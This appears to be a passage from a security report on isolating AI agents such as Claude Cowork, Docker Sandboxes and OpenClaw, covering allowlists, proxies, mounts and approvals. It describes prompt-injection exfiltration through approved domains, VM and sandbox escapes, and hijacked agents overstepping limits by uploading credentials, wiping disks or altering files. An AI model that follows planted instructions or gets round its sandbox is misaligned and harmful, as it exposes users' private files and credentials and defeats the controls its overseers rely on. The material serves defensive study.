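Anthropic had known since October 2025 that files could leave this way. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Johann Rehberger found the route in the sandbox where Claude's chat service runs code. In his demonstration, a document got Claude to save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and several uploads were possible. His first attempt worked, but Claude then refused until he found a different wording.

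Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as an out-of-scope model safety issue, but reversed the decision five days later and confirmed that such leaks count as vulnerabilities. When Cowork came out about eleven weeks after the report, files could still be sent out the same way.

At launch, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Simon Willison that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise an injection. Anthropic itself used a virtual machine because it thought office workers couldn't judge a shell command. If that is right, they are also unlikely to notice that one of many commands contains somebody else's key.

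### Why the filter let the files through

The network filter worked as designed. It checked whether the destination was on the allowlist, and Anthropic's API was on the list because Cowork needed it to run. The filter didn't check the API key in the request, which determines whose account receives the file. Anthropic's servers therefore received a valid request to store a file in a customer's account.

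Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Logs are little help after files have been sent out, because they record the transfer as a successful, authorised request. Companies can now inspect local sessions through a beta feature that runs their security-monitoring software in the guest virtual machine.

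Suppose a letting agency wants Claude to draw up a monthly report. Claude needs to call the model, download the agency's script from GitHub and install a charting package from npm. The allowlist has an entry for each of these three tasks, and the virtual machine still uses its January 2026 filter. The GitHub and npm entries permit what PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes.

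- **api.anthropic.com.** The agency wants Claude to be able to call the model. The entry also permits uploads to any Anthropic account whose key the agent has been given, as well as conversations on that account, which could contain stolen text. Some requests can make Anthropic's servers fetch other web addresses, so data might travel onward from there.
- **github.com.** The agency wants the script. The same entry lets the agent upload documents to a public repository or post them as a gist, a shared piece of text. An attacker can also leave new instructions on GitHub for the agent to collect, which gives the attacker a command channel.
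- **registry.npmjs.org.** The agency wants the charting package. Anyone with a free account can publish a package, so the agent can publish one that contains the agency's files. It can also install one that the attacker has published, and then the attacker's code runs in the virtual machine.

The agency thought it was allowing one service and two downloads, but each entry also gives an attacker somewhere to upload files. The attacker can include the necessary login in the planted text, as PromptArmor did. PromptArmor mentions GitHub and npm only in a general warning about allowlists, and doesn't report trying to send files from Cowork to either one. Rehberger also thought that other approved addresses might allow similar attacks. The leak through a GitHub comment, described in the section on Devin, makes this easy to believe.

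Other common entries are riskier than they look. Google Docs shares its address with Google Forms, so an agent can submit data to an attacker's form with an ordinary web request and no login. A wildcard entry for all of Amazon's cloud addresses includes any storage bucket an attacker rents. PromptArmor advises approving exact hostnames and avoiding wildcards. This works well for a storage bucket with its own hostname, but not for GitHub, where the agency's repositories and the attacker's share a hostname.

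### Anthropic's fix

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic was sending out an update to the virtual machine within days of the demonstration. The fix that Anthropic later described is the decrypting proxy, which opens every request to Anthropic's API and looks for the token that Cowork issued to that session. The proxy blocks requests with any other key. It also blocks the request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

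Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An attacker's key is valid and becomes suspicious only when it is used from someone else's Cowork session, which can be detected inside the virtual machine. The result is close to Rehberger's October proposal to let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

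This closes the route PromptArmor used, no matter how persuasive the injection is, but it has no effect at the other approved addresses. Pluto Security found that the proxy passed traffic to GitHub, PyPI and npm without decrypting it, so Cowork could check the site's name but not whether Claude was downloading or uploading, or whose account it was using. For the letting agency, two of the three upload routes would still be open.

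Extending the fix to npm would probably be fairly easy. Installing a package doesn't require permission to publish one, so a rule that allows only downloads would be enough. GitHub is harder because the proxy would have to identify the user's login and reject all others, and a hijacked agent could still use that login to post a document publicly. Anthropic would also have to decrypt traffic between its customers and other companies, which some customers may not want.

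Another weakness of a filter that doesn't decrypt traffic is that it reads the site's name from the unencrypted start of the connection, but the encrypted request inside can name a different site. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for a competing sandbox, warns that some servers hosting many sites will pass such a request to the site named inside it, though many refuse. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found a different flaw in Vercel's filter that could let an agent leak data through an approved server. It reports no known attacks and no fix as of mid-October.

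### What each network policy rules out

| Policy | Tasks it rules out | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open egress | None | Send any file it can read to any server |
| Allowlist | Research on sites that nobody approved in advance | Use every function at the approved addresses |
| Allowlist with an inspecting proxy | Requests the rules forbid, and work with programs that reject the proxy's certificate | Misuse the requests the rules permit |
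| No network | Installing packages, fetching code and using live data | Damage files, and use any tools that connect from outside the sandbox |

Open egress is Vercel's default and the riskiest of the four settings in Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*. It suits tasks with a lot of browsing and no private files, but most office work involves private files and little browsing.

With the sandbox's network turned off, Claude can still build spreadsheets, convert documents and analyse data with the packages already installed. New Enterprise organisations start with this setting, while individual plans allow package registries by default. Anthropic claims that turning the network off entirely removes the risk of a leak from the sandbox, but it warns on the same page that connectors can still communicate. An agent that can read a confidential file and send email through a connector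 could therefore still leak the file.

An empty allowlist may not fully isolate the sandbox either. In the government version of Claude's desktop app, the sandbox can still reach the Claude service's address, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*. This is hard to avoid in a tool that depends on its vendor's servers, and it makes it more important to check whose account a request uses.

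Inspecting proxies fall between the two. Vercel's can examine the path, method and headers of a request, so a customer could permit downloads from one part of a site and reject everything else. Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar proxy, which gives each sandbox its own certificate authority and keeps access tokens outside the sandbox. The main drawback is that customers must write rules for every service and update them when the service changes. The rules are also easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, a rule that selects certain requests doesn't block the others, so a customer who forgets to add a final rejection rule hasn't restricted anything. These proxies also can't inspect every kind of connection. Vercel's can limit which database a sandbox contacts over the Postgres protocol, for instance, but can't add a credential to that traffic.

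Another option is to change the policy during a task. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, recommends opening the package registry during set-up and closing it before untrusted code runs. The letting agency would install the charting package first, then cut off npm before Claude reads any documents from outside. This is a good compromise when a task's needs are known in advance, but a poor one if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package. Cowork doesn't support it within a session, because changes to its network settings apply only to new sessions.

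The victim in PromptArmor's attack wanted a folder of documents analysed, which required no outside website. In January 2026 the agent loop still ran inside the virtual machine and had to reach Anthropic's API, so blocking outside websites wouldn't have protected him. Only a check on the account could have stopped the loan estimate from being sent out.

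## Claude Cowork and others: shared folders, saved volumes and clipboards

The loan estimate in PromptArmor's test came from a folder the user had deliberately shared with Cowork. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that a local session on a Mac could also reach files nobody had shared. They connected one folder to a new session and sent the agent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without triggering a permission prompt. The researchers, who ran the attack on their own Mac, called it SharedRoot. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), published the day after the disclosure, found no confirmed real attacks.

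The test shows what code running in the virtual machine could reach, whoever had asked for it. The researchers sent the message themselves, so the test doesn't measure how easily a planted document would get Claude to run such code.

### A view of the whole disk

According to SOCRadar, the researchers found that the host shared its whole filesystem with the guest, with write access, but only the guest's administrator account could open the share. Claude's code ran under an ordinary account, which could access only the folder the user had chosen.

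The agent was therefore confined to one folder only as long as the guest's kernel kept the two accounts apart. A flaw in that kernel (CVE-2026-46331) let the ordinary account gain administrator rights. The agent could then use the administrator's wider access to read or change anything the logged-in Mac user could.

The hypervisor worked as intended. It kept the guest out of the host's memory and running programs, and the file-sharing service exposed only what Cowork had configured it to share. The mistake was to share so much and rely on the guest to block access to most of it. People use virtual machines largely because a hostile program may take over the guest's kernel, so the design should have assumed that this would eventually happen. Ubuntu and Red Hat rate the severity of the kernel flaw at 6.7 out of 10, and the Linux kernel's maintainers rate it at 7.8. On an ordinary computer,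 the flaw gives a program more rights on the machine where it is already running, but Cowork's mount extended those rights to a second machine, the host.

Anthropic had written in May 2026 that, apart from the chosen folder and a settings folder, "nothing else on the host is visible". That was true for the account Claude used, but the guest's administrator could see more. Anthropic had deliberately kept the isolation mechanisms inside the guest minimal because it relied on two mechanisms outside the guest for the rest. In the version Accomplish AI tested, those two evidently did not enforce the limit to one folder.

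The user's keychain stays encrypted even if somebody copies it, but SSH keys and cloud credentials are often stored in ordinary files. Write access may be worse than read access, because an attacker who changes the file that a terminal loads at startup can run code on the Mac itself, outside the virtual machine and its network filter. SOCRadar therefore tells defenders to look for changes to startup files, browser profiles and the programs that macOS launches at login.

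Accomplish AI didn't establish whether the attack works on Windows. Armadin's attack on the Windows version also gained administrator rights in the guest, SC Media reports, but it started on the host, so a hijacked agent couldn't have used it to get out.

### Anthropic's handling of the report

Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed because they were running local sessions. The estimate includes everyone with the vulnerable set-up, whether or not they were attacked.

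Anthropic closed the report as "informative", the label it had given Zenity's findings, and treated the researchers' further suggestions as optional extra protection. News reports disagree about what happened next. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) refers to users affected before a patch. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Anthropic issued no direct fix, and that the next version ran tasks in the cloud by default. The second account fits the "informative" label better. If it is correct, people who kept running Cowork locally stayed exposed unless they tightened the configuration themselves, which few office workers could do.

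The label seems too mild, because Cowork routinely runs code in the guest and the virtual machine was there to contain that code. In Anthropic's favour, the attack needed a flaw in a kernel Anthropic didn't write, as well as code already running in the guest. Updating the guest's kernel closes this route to the administrator account, but if the host still shares its whole disk, the next similar kernel flaw will open another. SOCRadar considers the broad mount the most consequential part of the chain.

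Cloud sessions don't have this problem, because the virtual machine is no longer on the user's Mac. The problem now mainly affects companies that still run local sessions.

### How strong the virtual machine itself is

SharedRoot went around the hypervisor, so it is weak evidence of how hard a hypervisor is to break. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products on six measures, including how much of the host each one exposes to attack, its record of known flaws and how quickly fixes arrive. It found clear architectural differences between microVMs, substitute kernels and ordinary containers, but not between products of the same type. A buyer worried about breakouts should therefore choose the type of sandbox before comparing brands.

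No type of sandbox is certain to contain an agent. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that a model built for security work broke out of an ordinary virtual machine when he told it to try. Few attackers would need to break out if the user has already shared a folder with the agent.

### Reading, changing and deleting

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, gives each agent its own microVM. If the user shares a folder with write access, the agent and the host work on the same files, so each change appears on the host immediately. Docker's *Isolation layers* states that nothing separates the agent's edits from the host's files in this mode.

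A hijacked agent can copy any secret it finds in the folder, and it can delete or alter the rest. Deletion is easy to notice, but a changed account number in one invoice out of 300 may go unnoticed until a customer has paid the wrong person. Docker advises against sharing cloud-synced folders because they are slow. Sharing them is also a security risk, because the syncing program will pass the agent's changes on to everyone else who uses the folder.

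### Links that lead outside the folder

Links in a shared folder can let an agent reach outside it, even if the mount is narrow. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and a program that opens the link normally opens the target instead. An agent that can write to the folder can create a link there, which a program on the host might then follow. Anthropic warns developers to resolve a path to its actual location before checking whether the agent may use it.

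Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a past flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Programs in its sandbox could create links to places outside the project. When Claude Code's main process, which ran outside the sandbox, later wrote to such a path, it followed the link and changed a file that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

Even a correct check of a file path can fail if the agent changes the path afterwards. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of publicly reported flaws, includes one from September 2026 with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. On Macs, the program that served shared files could follow a link that a malicious guest had put in place of a folder. The guest could then read or change files elsewhere on the host, and might run code there. Another flaw from the same day, scored 8.7, let a guest connect to programs on the host through a path that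 Docker had already checked and approved.

A hard link is a second name for the same file, so unlike a symbolic link, it has no target for a program to look up. If a file in the shared folder also has a name somewhere else, the agent can change it through the folder, and Docker's access rules don't prevent this because they apply only to the path the agent used. Anthropic stops anyone from making hard links in a folder connected to Cowork. This breaks a few ordinary commands, such as one way of copying a code repository, and presumably doesn't affect hard links that existed before the session.

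Of the 12 flaws that stack.watch lists for Docker Sandboxes in 2026, six involve files or paths passed between the sandbox and the host. Their scores average 7.7, against 5.5 for the other six. One product's record proves little about other products, and the entries describe flaws rather than attacks. Still, the pattern suggests that connections to the host deserve more attention than they usually get from people comparing kernels and hypervisors.

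### Files that programs on the host run later

A hijacked agent may not need a link if it can write a file that something outside the sandbox will run. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security demonstrate seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

In four of the seven, the agent changed a file in the project folder, as the rules allowed, and a program outside the sandbox then ran that file or followed instructions in it. Programming projects contain many files that tell an editor how to build, test or start the software, and the editor may act on them as soon as someone opens the folder. This was reasonable when colleagues wrote these files and reviewed each other's changes, but an attacker may now write them through the agent.

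The other three findings had different causes. In one, agents could send commands to Docker's service on the host, which had far more power than they did. In another, Codex approved a command because its name looked harmless, without checking what its options could make it do. In the third, Antigravity's sandbox relied on an incomplete list of forbidden actions.

Most of these tools confine the agent with rules on the user's computer, but a virtual machine with a writable mount has the same weakness, because the host reads the files the agent can change. Docker Sandboxes, which runs the agent in a microVM, had this flaw until version 0.50.0. A sandbox with write access could change the settings of a code repository on the host. When the user later collected the agent's work, Docker's program on the host ran Git with those settings, which could start a program of the attacker's choice outside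 the microVM, with the user's permissions.

Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports but lowered their rating, because an attacker would first have to get the user to trust a malicious repository. That is a weak defence for a coding tool, since developers often open unfamiliar repositories. Pillar sells software that monitors for these handovers, so it has an interest in making them sound common, but the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

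Office workers share fewer folders of this kind with an agent, but they are still at some risk because a spreadsheet with macros can also run code when somebody opens it.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that tools ask for approval when an agent changes a file that could cause something to run on the host. They also recommend putting the programs that read such files under the same restrictions as the agent, where possible. The second measure is better because it doesn't depend on a tired user reading another prompt, but it requires changes to editors and extensions that the agent's vendor may not control.

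### What a read-only folder prevents

Sharing a folder read-only should prevent all the changes described above, if the host enforces the restriction. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that Docker Sandboxes applied the read-only restriction just inside the guest. The folder was still writable on the host's side, and an ordinary program in the sandbox could write to it by another path. This is the same mistake as in SharedRoot, on a smaller scale, but here the agent didn't need administrator rights.

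Even a working read-only mount lets the agent read everything in the folder. PromptArmor's attack would have succeeded against one, because the agent only had to read the loan estimate and send it. In programming projects, the file usually exposed is .env, a settings file where developers keep passwords and keys. They normally tell Git to ignore it, which keeps it out of the published code, but the agent can still read it in the folder.

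Anthropic tells companies that manage their own Claude desktop app not to put a user's home folder on the list of folders Claude may use, even as read-only. Claude can read every folder on the list, and the home folder contains SSH keys. The read-only setting also applies only in Cowork, so an administrator who relies on it could leave the home folder's startup files writable in the same app's coding sessions.

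### Saved volumes and disk images

A mount passes files from the host to the agent, and a volume, which is storage that outlives the container using it, can pass them from one session to the next. An experimental version of Docker's sandboxes stored the user's login in a volume. Docker's *Configure Claude Code* explains that the first sandbox asked the user for an Anthropic API key and saved it there. Every later Claude sandbox mounted that volume and used the key, even if the user had deleted the first sandbox.

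This saved people from entering the key again, but it also made the key available in each new session, where a hijacked agent could presumably read it. Deleting a sandbox after a suspicious session would have left the key in the volume, and the attacker might already have had a copy. Docker also offered a mode that saved nothing, in which the user logged in by hand for each container.

According to Docker's *Architecture*, a credential broker on the host now keeps the key out of the sandbox. In October 2026, stack.watch listed a flaw in the broker that could let a request go out under an attacker's account, much as in PromptArmor's attack on Cowork. Another flaw could return a user's login tokens to the sandbox unmasked.

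SSH keys also stay on the host, but by default any program in the sandbox can have the host use them to log in to a server or sign data. Users who don't need this should probably turn it off.

Everything else in a Docker sandbox, including installed packages, the agent's history and any private copy of a code repository, remains after the sandbox stops, until the user deletes it. Wiping the disk at every start, as Cowork did, is safer, but the agent may then have to reinstall the same packages each time. Docker also keeps a store of skills, or reusable instructions for agents, which several sandboxes share. An agent that could write to this store might influence all the others, but it is read-only by default.

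Wiping a session helps only if the disk image the fresh copy is made from is clean. On a user's computer, that image is a file on the host. An attacker with the access that SharedRoot gave might have been able to alter it and control later sessions too, if the Mac user's account had permission to change it. This is an inference from the design, and reports of the demonstration don't mention it.

### Clipboards

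Virtual machine and remote desktop programs often let two computers share a clipboard, so the user can copy a web address on one and paste it on the other. People easily forget that the feature is on.

If the guest can read the host's clipboard, the agent may see whatever the user copied last. This may have nothing to do with the agent's task, and it could be a password, since many people copy passwords from a password manager. If the guest can write to the host's clipboard, the agent can replace what the user is about to paste. The user could then paste the agent's command into a terminal and run it on the host, outside the sandbox, or paste the wrong bank account number and send a payment to it.

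Docker Sandboxes lets a program in a local sandbox write text to the host's clipboard but not read text that is already there. The program can read images only if the user turns that on. This protects copied passwords, but writing to the clipboard can still lead to code running on the host. Docker advises users to check the clipboard before they paste anything after running untrusted code, but few people will remember to do this every time.

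None of the attacks described so far, from Rehberger's first test to SharedRoot, used a shared clipboard, so the risk is inferred from how the feature works. Turning off clipboard sharing causes little inconvenience in a session where the agent works alone. A user who often pastes text into the agent's desktop will find it more annoying, and might instead allow copying only from host to guest and keep passwords off the clipboard while the agent is running.

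### One website folder, shared in different ways

Suppose a shop owner wants an agent to correct the text on 12 pages of her website. The website's folder contains 400 files, including one that holds the password to her web hosting account and six settings files that her editing software acts on automatically. Her home folder contains 90,000 files in all. The agent reads a planted instruction and follows it.

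| | Folder shared with write access | Folder shared read-only | Copies of the 12 pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can read | 400 | 400 | 12 |
| Hosting password | Exposed | Exposed | Not in the sandbox |
| Files on the host that the agent can change | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Editor settings it can change | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| How the finished pages reach the host | Immediately, without a check | From a separate output folder | She copies them back |

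These figures assume that the host enforces the limits. With SharedRoot's design, an agent that became the guest's administrator could read and change all 90,000 files in the first two cases. It could do the same in the third if the product gave the guest access to the disk even when nobody had shared a folder. The shop owner can't tell from the folder she picked whether the host enforces the limits.

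Copying is the best choice here because the agent needs only 3% of the files. Even with copying, one of the finished pages might contain a script that attacks the shop's customers, so she still has to compare the 12 pages with the originals before she publishes them.

### What the precautions cost

Copying works well for small, well-defined tasks and badly for an agent that has to search a large archive. For code, Docker offers a middle way called clone mode, which shares the repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy to edit. Changes in that copy reach the host only when the user fetches them. The agent can still read the original, including the .env file. To prevent that, a user can create a sandbox with no shared project folder.

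The program that copies files out of a sandbox can also have security flaws. In *CopyEscape*, the researcher who posts as ronmasas reported that a malicious container could create or overwrite files on the user's computer when the user copied something out of it. Docker Sandboxes had the same problem until version 0.38.0, and stack.watch listed another flaw in the Docker Sandboxes copy command in November 2026. Copying is still safer than a writable mount, because both attacks required the user to start a copy, whereas a hijacked agent can write to the mount at any time during the session.

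Sharing a narrower folder is the simplest precaution, and it limits what a hijacked agent can reach even if other safeguards fail. In the company-managed version of Claude's desktop app, administrators can list the folders that users may share and make some of them read-only. The app checks where a path really leads, and on Windows only the user can attach a network drive, using a dialogue box that the agent can't operate. However, a task often needs files from several places, and sharing one parent folder that contains them all is quicker than attaching each one.

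Cowork also has a mode in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This would protect a mounted folder from an attack like HiddenLayer's, in which Claude wiped the disk. The agent can presumably still erase a document's contents by overwriting them, so the mode is more useful against accidents than against an attacker. The agent also can't delete its own unwanted drafts, so they accumulate in the folder.

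Restoring a snapshot reverts the guest's own disk but not a folder mounted from the host, which keeps every change the agent made. The host therefore needs its own backups, stored where the guest can't reach them. If the snapshot was taken after the hijack, restoring it brings back whatever the attacker had installed by then.

Reviewing files before the host uses them catches things that the other measures miss, but it takes the most time. Docker tells users to treat an agent's changes like a contribution from a stranger. Even a careful developer may overlook some of them, because Git can run small programs, called hooks, that don't appear in its usual list of changes. Docker recommends checking those separately, along with build files, editor settings and the agent's own configuration. That may take a developer a few minutes, but an office worker whose agent has reorganised 400 documents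 can't realistically read them all, and would do better to keep the originals and let the agent work on a copy.

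## OpenClaw and desktop agents run on people's own computers

Cowork came with a virtual machine for every user. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread in early 2026, runs commands directly on its owner's computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. Without a sandbox, a hijacked OpenClaw agent can start with access to nearly everything its owner can open.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic objected to the name, so he changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw within days. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the installations it could see grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. By May, OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to Pirch and colleagues, although a star is more like a bookmark than a sign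 of use. Steinberger had by then announced a move to OpenAI, Kasabji reports in *The OpenClaw security crisis*.

### What OpenClaw can reach

The main part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. The owner messages it through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat service. The gateway passes the message to a model and carries out whatever the model requests. It can run shell commands, read and write files, drive a browser and send messages from the owner's accounts. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds that it can take screenshots and control desktop applications. The agent can also run commands on a Mac that the owner has paired with the gateway.

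The gateway keeps its secrets in a folder in the owner's home directory. OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to assume that anything in that folder may be sensitive, including the WhatsApp login, the model's API keys and transcripts of old conversations. The browser is better separated, because by default the agent gets its own profile, which starts without the owner's logins. An owner can connect the agent to an everyday Chrome profile instead, but the maintainers warn that the agent can then act as the owner in every account that profile can reach.

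Owners can add skills to the agent, many of them from a public registry called ClawHub. A skill can include its own programs, so installing one may mean running a stranger's code with the gateway's permissions.

### The sandbox and its defaults

In February 2026, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) described Docker containers as an optional way to run the agent's tools, which otherwise ran on the host. By September, users could choose between Docker, the similar program Podman, a remote machine, and a sandboxing system called OpenShell. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that sandboxing was still off by default and that commands ran on the host without approval prompts.

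The maintainers chose this setting deliberately, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls it "intentional UX" for an assistant with one trusted operator. The maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attacker also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since nobody can patch prompt injection as a single flaw. But with the sandbox off and no approvals required, a hijacked agent has very little to get past. These defaults conflict with the same page's advice to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what manipulation can achieve.

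OpenClaw's sandbox is strict once someone turns it on. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the container has no network access, a read-only system disk and no view of the agent's normal workspace. The gateway and its credentials stay outside the container, a separation that Anthropic's 2024 demo container lacked. However, a set-up command that installs extra packages needs network access, a writable disk and administrator rights, none of which the default container provides. An owner who wants a useful sandbox therefore has to loosen some restrictions and know which ones are safe to loosen.

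OpenClaw's August 2026 release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe four new permission levels for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full access. The release also let some credentials reach their destination without appearing in text the model can see. Existing sessions without a permission level kept their old settings, so people who installed OpenClaw during the January rush benefited less than newcomers who chose a stricter level.

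For coding work, OpenClaw can now use a throwaway cloud machine that holds no permanent keys and gets credentials that expire after ten minutes. This is much better than the default, but again the owner has to choose it.

### The advice users received

OpenClaw's maintainers recommend starting with the least access that works, keeping secrets out of the agent's reach, and using the strongest available model. They also suggest having a separate agent without powerful tools read untrusted material and pass on a summary. If a company's staff share an agent, they advise running it on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, and warn against signing it in to personal Apple or Google accounts. Yet in May 2026 their list of common set-ups began with "Personal agent: full access, no sandbox". A private user could reasonably have concluded that the strict advice was meant for companies.

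Steinberger was blunter about who should use it at all. Enterprise Security Tech quotes his warning that "Most non-techies should not install this."

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) says people should not run OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. For evaluation, it recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical device. The agent should have its own accounts with few permissions and access only non-sensitive data. Microsoft also advises checking the agent's saved instructions for changes and rebuilding the machine regularly, on the assumption that someone will eventually compromise it.

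Anthropic similarly advises developers to use virtual machines or containers, and *Is Claude Safe?* (Ganglani, 2026) repeats this advice for people who let Claude operate their desktop. But when Claude uses the computer through Cowork, it works on the real desktop, outside Cowork's virtual machine. To follow the advice, a user would have to run the whole Claude app inside another virtual machine, which would remove most of the reason for giving Claude the real desktop.

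### How many users isolated their agents

The published counts don't answer this question. They cover installations that a scanner could find from the internet, and they vary widely:

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations found |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | More than 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 addresses |
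| During the RSAC security conference | Cato Networks, using Censys data | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 confirmed live |

The second and third figures come from Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* and SiliconANGLE (2026). Claw Times reports the half-million figure, and *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives the last one. The two largest figures are both based on Censys data, but one is about eight times the other. The lower one is a more trustworthy count of working installations because it includes only hosts that responded to a probe designed to recognise OpenClaw.

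None of the five figures measures isolation. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so scanners can't see a typical installation on a laptop at home. They also miss installations that people reach through a private tunnel. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenClaw opens its control page to every network by default, but this conflicts with Censys and the project's documentation.

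A visible installation may be one of the better isolated ones. At least 30% of those that Censys found in January appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud, away from the owner's personal files, and most of the control pages still asked for an access token. The count would include an agent run on a separate machine, as Microsoft advises, if its control page was left visible, but probably not one run on a laptop full of tax returns and passwords.

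OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default, and that default is the best clue to how people used it. People often leave settings alone, so most personal installations probably had no sandbox. Some of those were on a rented server or a spare computer, but you can't tell which ones from the setting.

### Why people run agents on the host

The best-supported explanation for running agents on people's own computers is that they are more useful there. Pirch and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent needs account credentials, local files and plug-ins for outside services to act on someone's behalf. Anthropic found a trade-off between safety and usefulness in its own products. Claude's chat service runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do little harm to the user's computer but can't work on the files there. Claude Code runs on the user's machine because a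 coding agent would have limited use without access to the files, shell and network.

This explains why people give agents access, but only partly why they run them without a sandbox. An agent that sorts mail needs access to the mailbox, but not to the photographs, SSH keys and browser history on the same disk.

Lack of skill is a weaker explanation than it seems. Krebs on Security (2026) describes these agents as popular with developers and IT workers, many of whom can start a container. United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* notes that installing OpenClaw already requires some familiarity with the command line. Isolating an agent well is the harder part. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, and concluded that running them securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot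 for enterprise AI security* predicts that even organisations with deep security experience will struggle. Malwarebytes' *OpenClaw* says safe use is still "experimental and technical". Even a capable user may put it off because of the work involved.

Defaults probably matter a great deal, because they make that delay permanent. Nobody has tested this by giving the same agent to two groups, with the sandbox on by default for one and off for the other. Still, TechSpot reports that the large August release left sandboxing off while improving several other protections, so the maintainers evidently expected most users to keep running the agent directly on the host.

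Some software needs the user's own operating system. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs inside a Linux layer, and Anthropic says commands in it can't start Windows programs. Some OpenClaw skills work only on a Mac. A photographer who wants an agent to use an editing program licensed for her Mac has a good reason to run the agent on that Mac. Mail, calendars and web research are poor reasons to run an agent on the user's own system, since a browser in a virtual machine can do the same work.

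Some users prefer a cheap second-hand laptop to a virtual machine, and this does stop the agent from reading files on their other computers. But if the owner signs the laptop in to the same mail and cloud accounts, the agent can still use those accounts. Signing in to a personal Apple or Google account may also sync documents and saved passwords to the laptop. Microsoft advises using both a separate device and separate accounts, and people who separate only the device get much less protection. It is unknown how many owners reuse their accounts in this way.

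Vendors have also made control of the real desktop look normal. Anthropic offers it in Cowork, and Claude in Chrome works in the user's logged-in browser. Ganglani still described Cowork's version as new in late March, two months after OpenClaw took off, so it can't explain the first wave of OpenClaw users. It may well explain why later users saw nothing unusual in letting an agent control their desktop. A warning against giving a free program that control is less convincing when a large AI company offers the same thing.

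### Why approval requests don't replace isolation

An agent on the host could in principle be safe if its owner checked every step. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. People approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic saw their attention slipping within weeks of launch.

Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. Measuring the danger would require knowing how many harmful requests people approved, and Anthropic doesn't give that number. The loss of attention is the more worrying finding. Chavez, who writes about using OpenClaw, thinks reflexive approval is worse than no check at all, presumably because the owner feels protected.

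Anthropic then added Claude Code's process sandbox. Claude could do most of its work within the sandbox's limits without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%. This is good evidence that isolation need not make an agent more tiresome to use. But it comes from programmers working on projects with a clearly defined folder, and an assistant that needs mail, chat and the web would run into the limits far more often.

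Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. This approach can work for someone who notices when a task is going wrong, but it is less suitable for an OpenClaw agent that works overnight while its owner is asleep.

Anthropic also offers a mode in which a second model decides which actions to approve. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the cases in which Claude goes further than the user wanted. The 17% figure doesn't measure how well the mode resists an attacker. Anthropic recommends using the mode inside a sandbox.

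Code can also run before the user has approved anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that allowed this in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and the project's settings file started the attacker's code before Claude Code had asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code read such files only after the user agrees. Running Claude Code in a virtual machine without the developer's own keys would have limited the damage even before the fix.

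### Anthropic's phishing test

An attacker can trick an agent's owner into passing the attacker's instructions to the agent. In Anthropic's internal phishing test of February 2026, a "can you run this for me?" email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague was enough to get Claude to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

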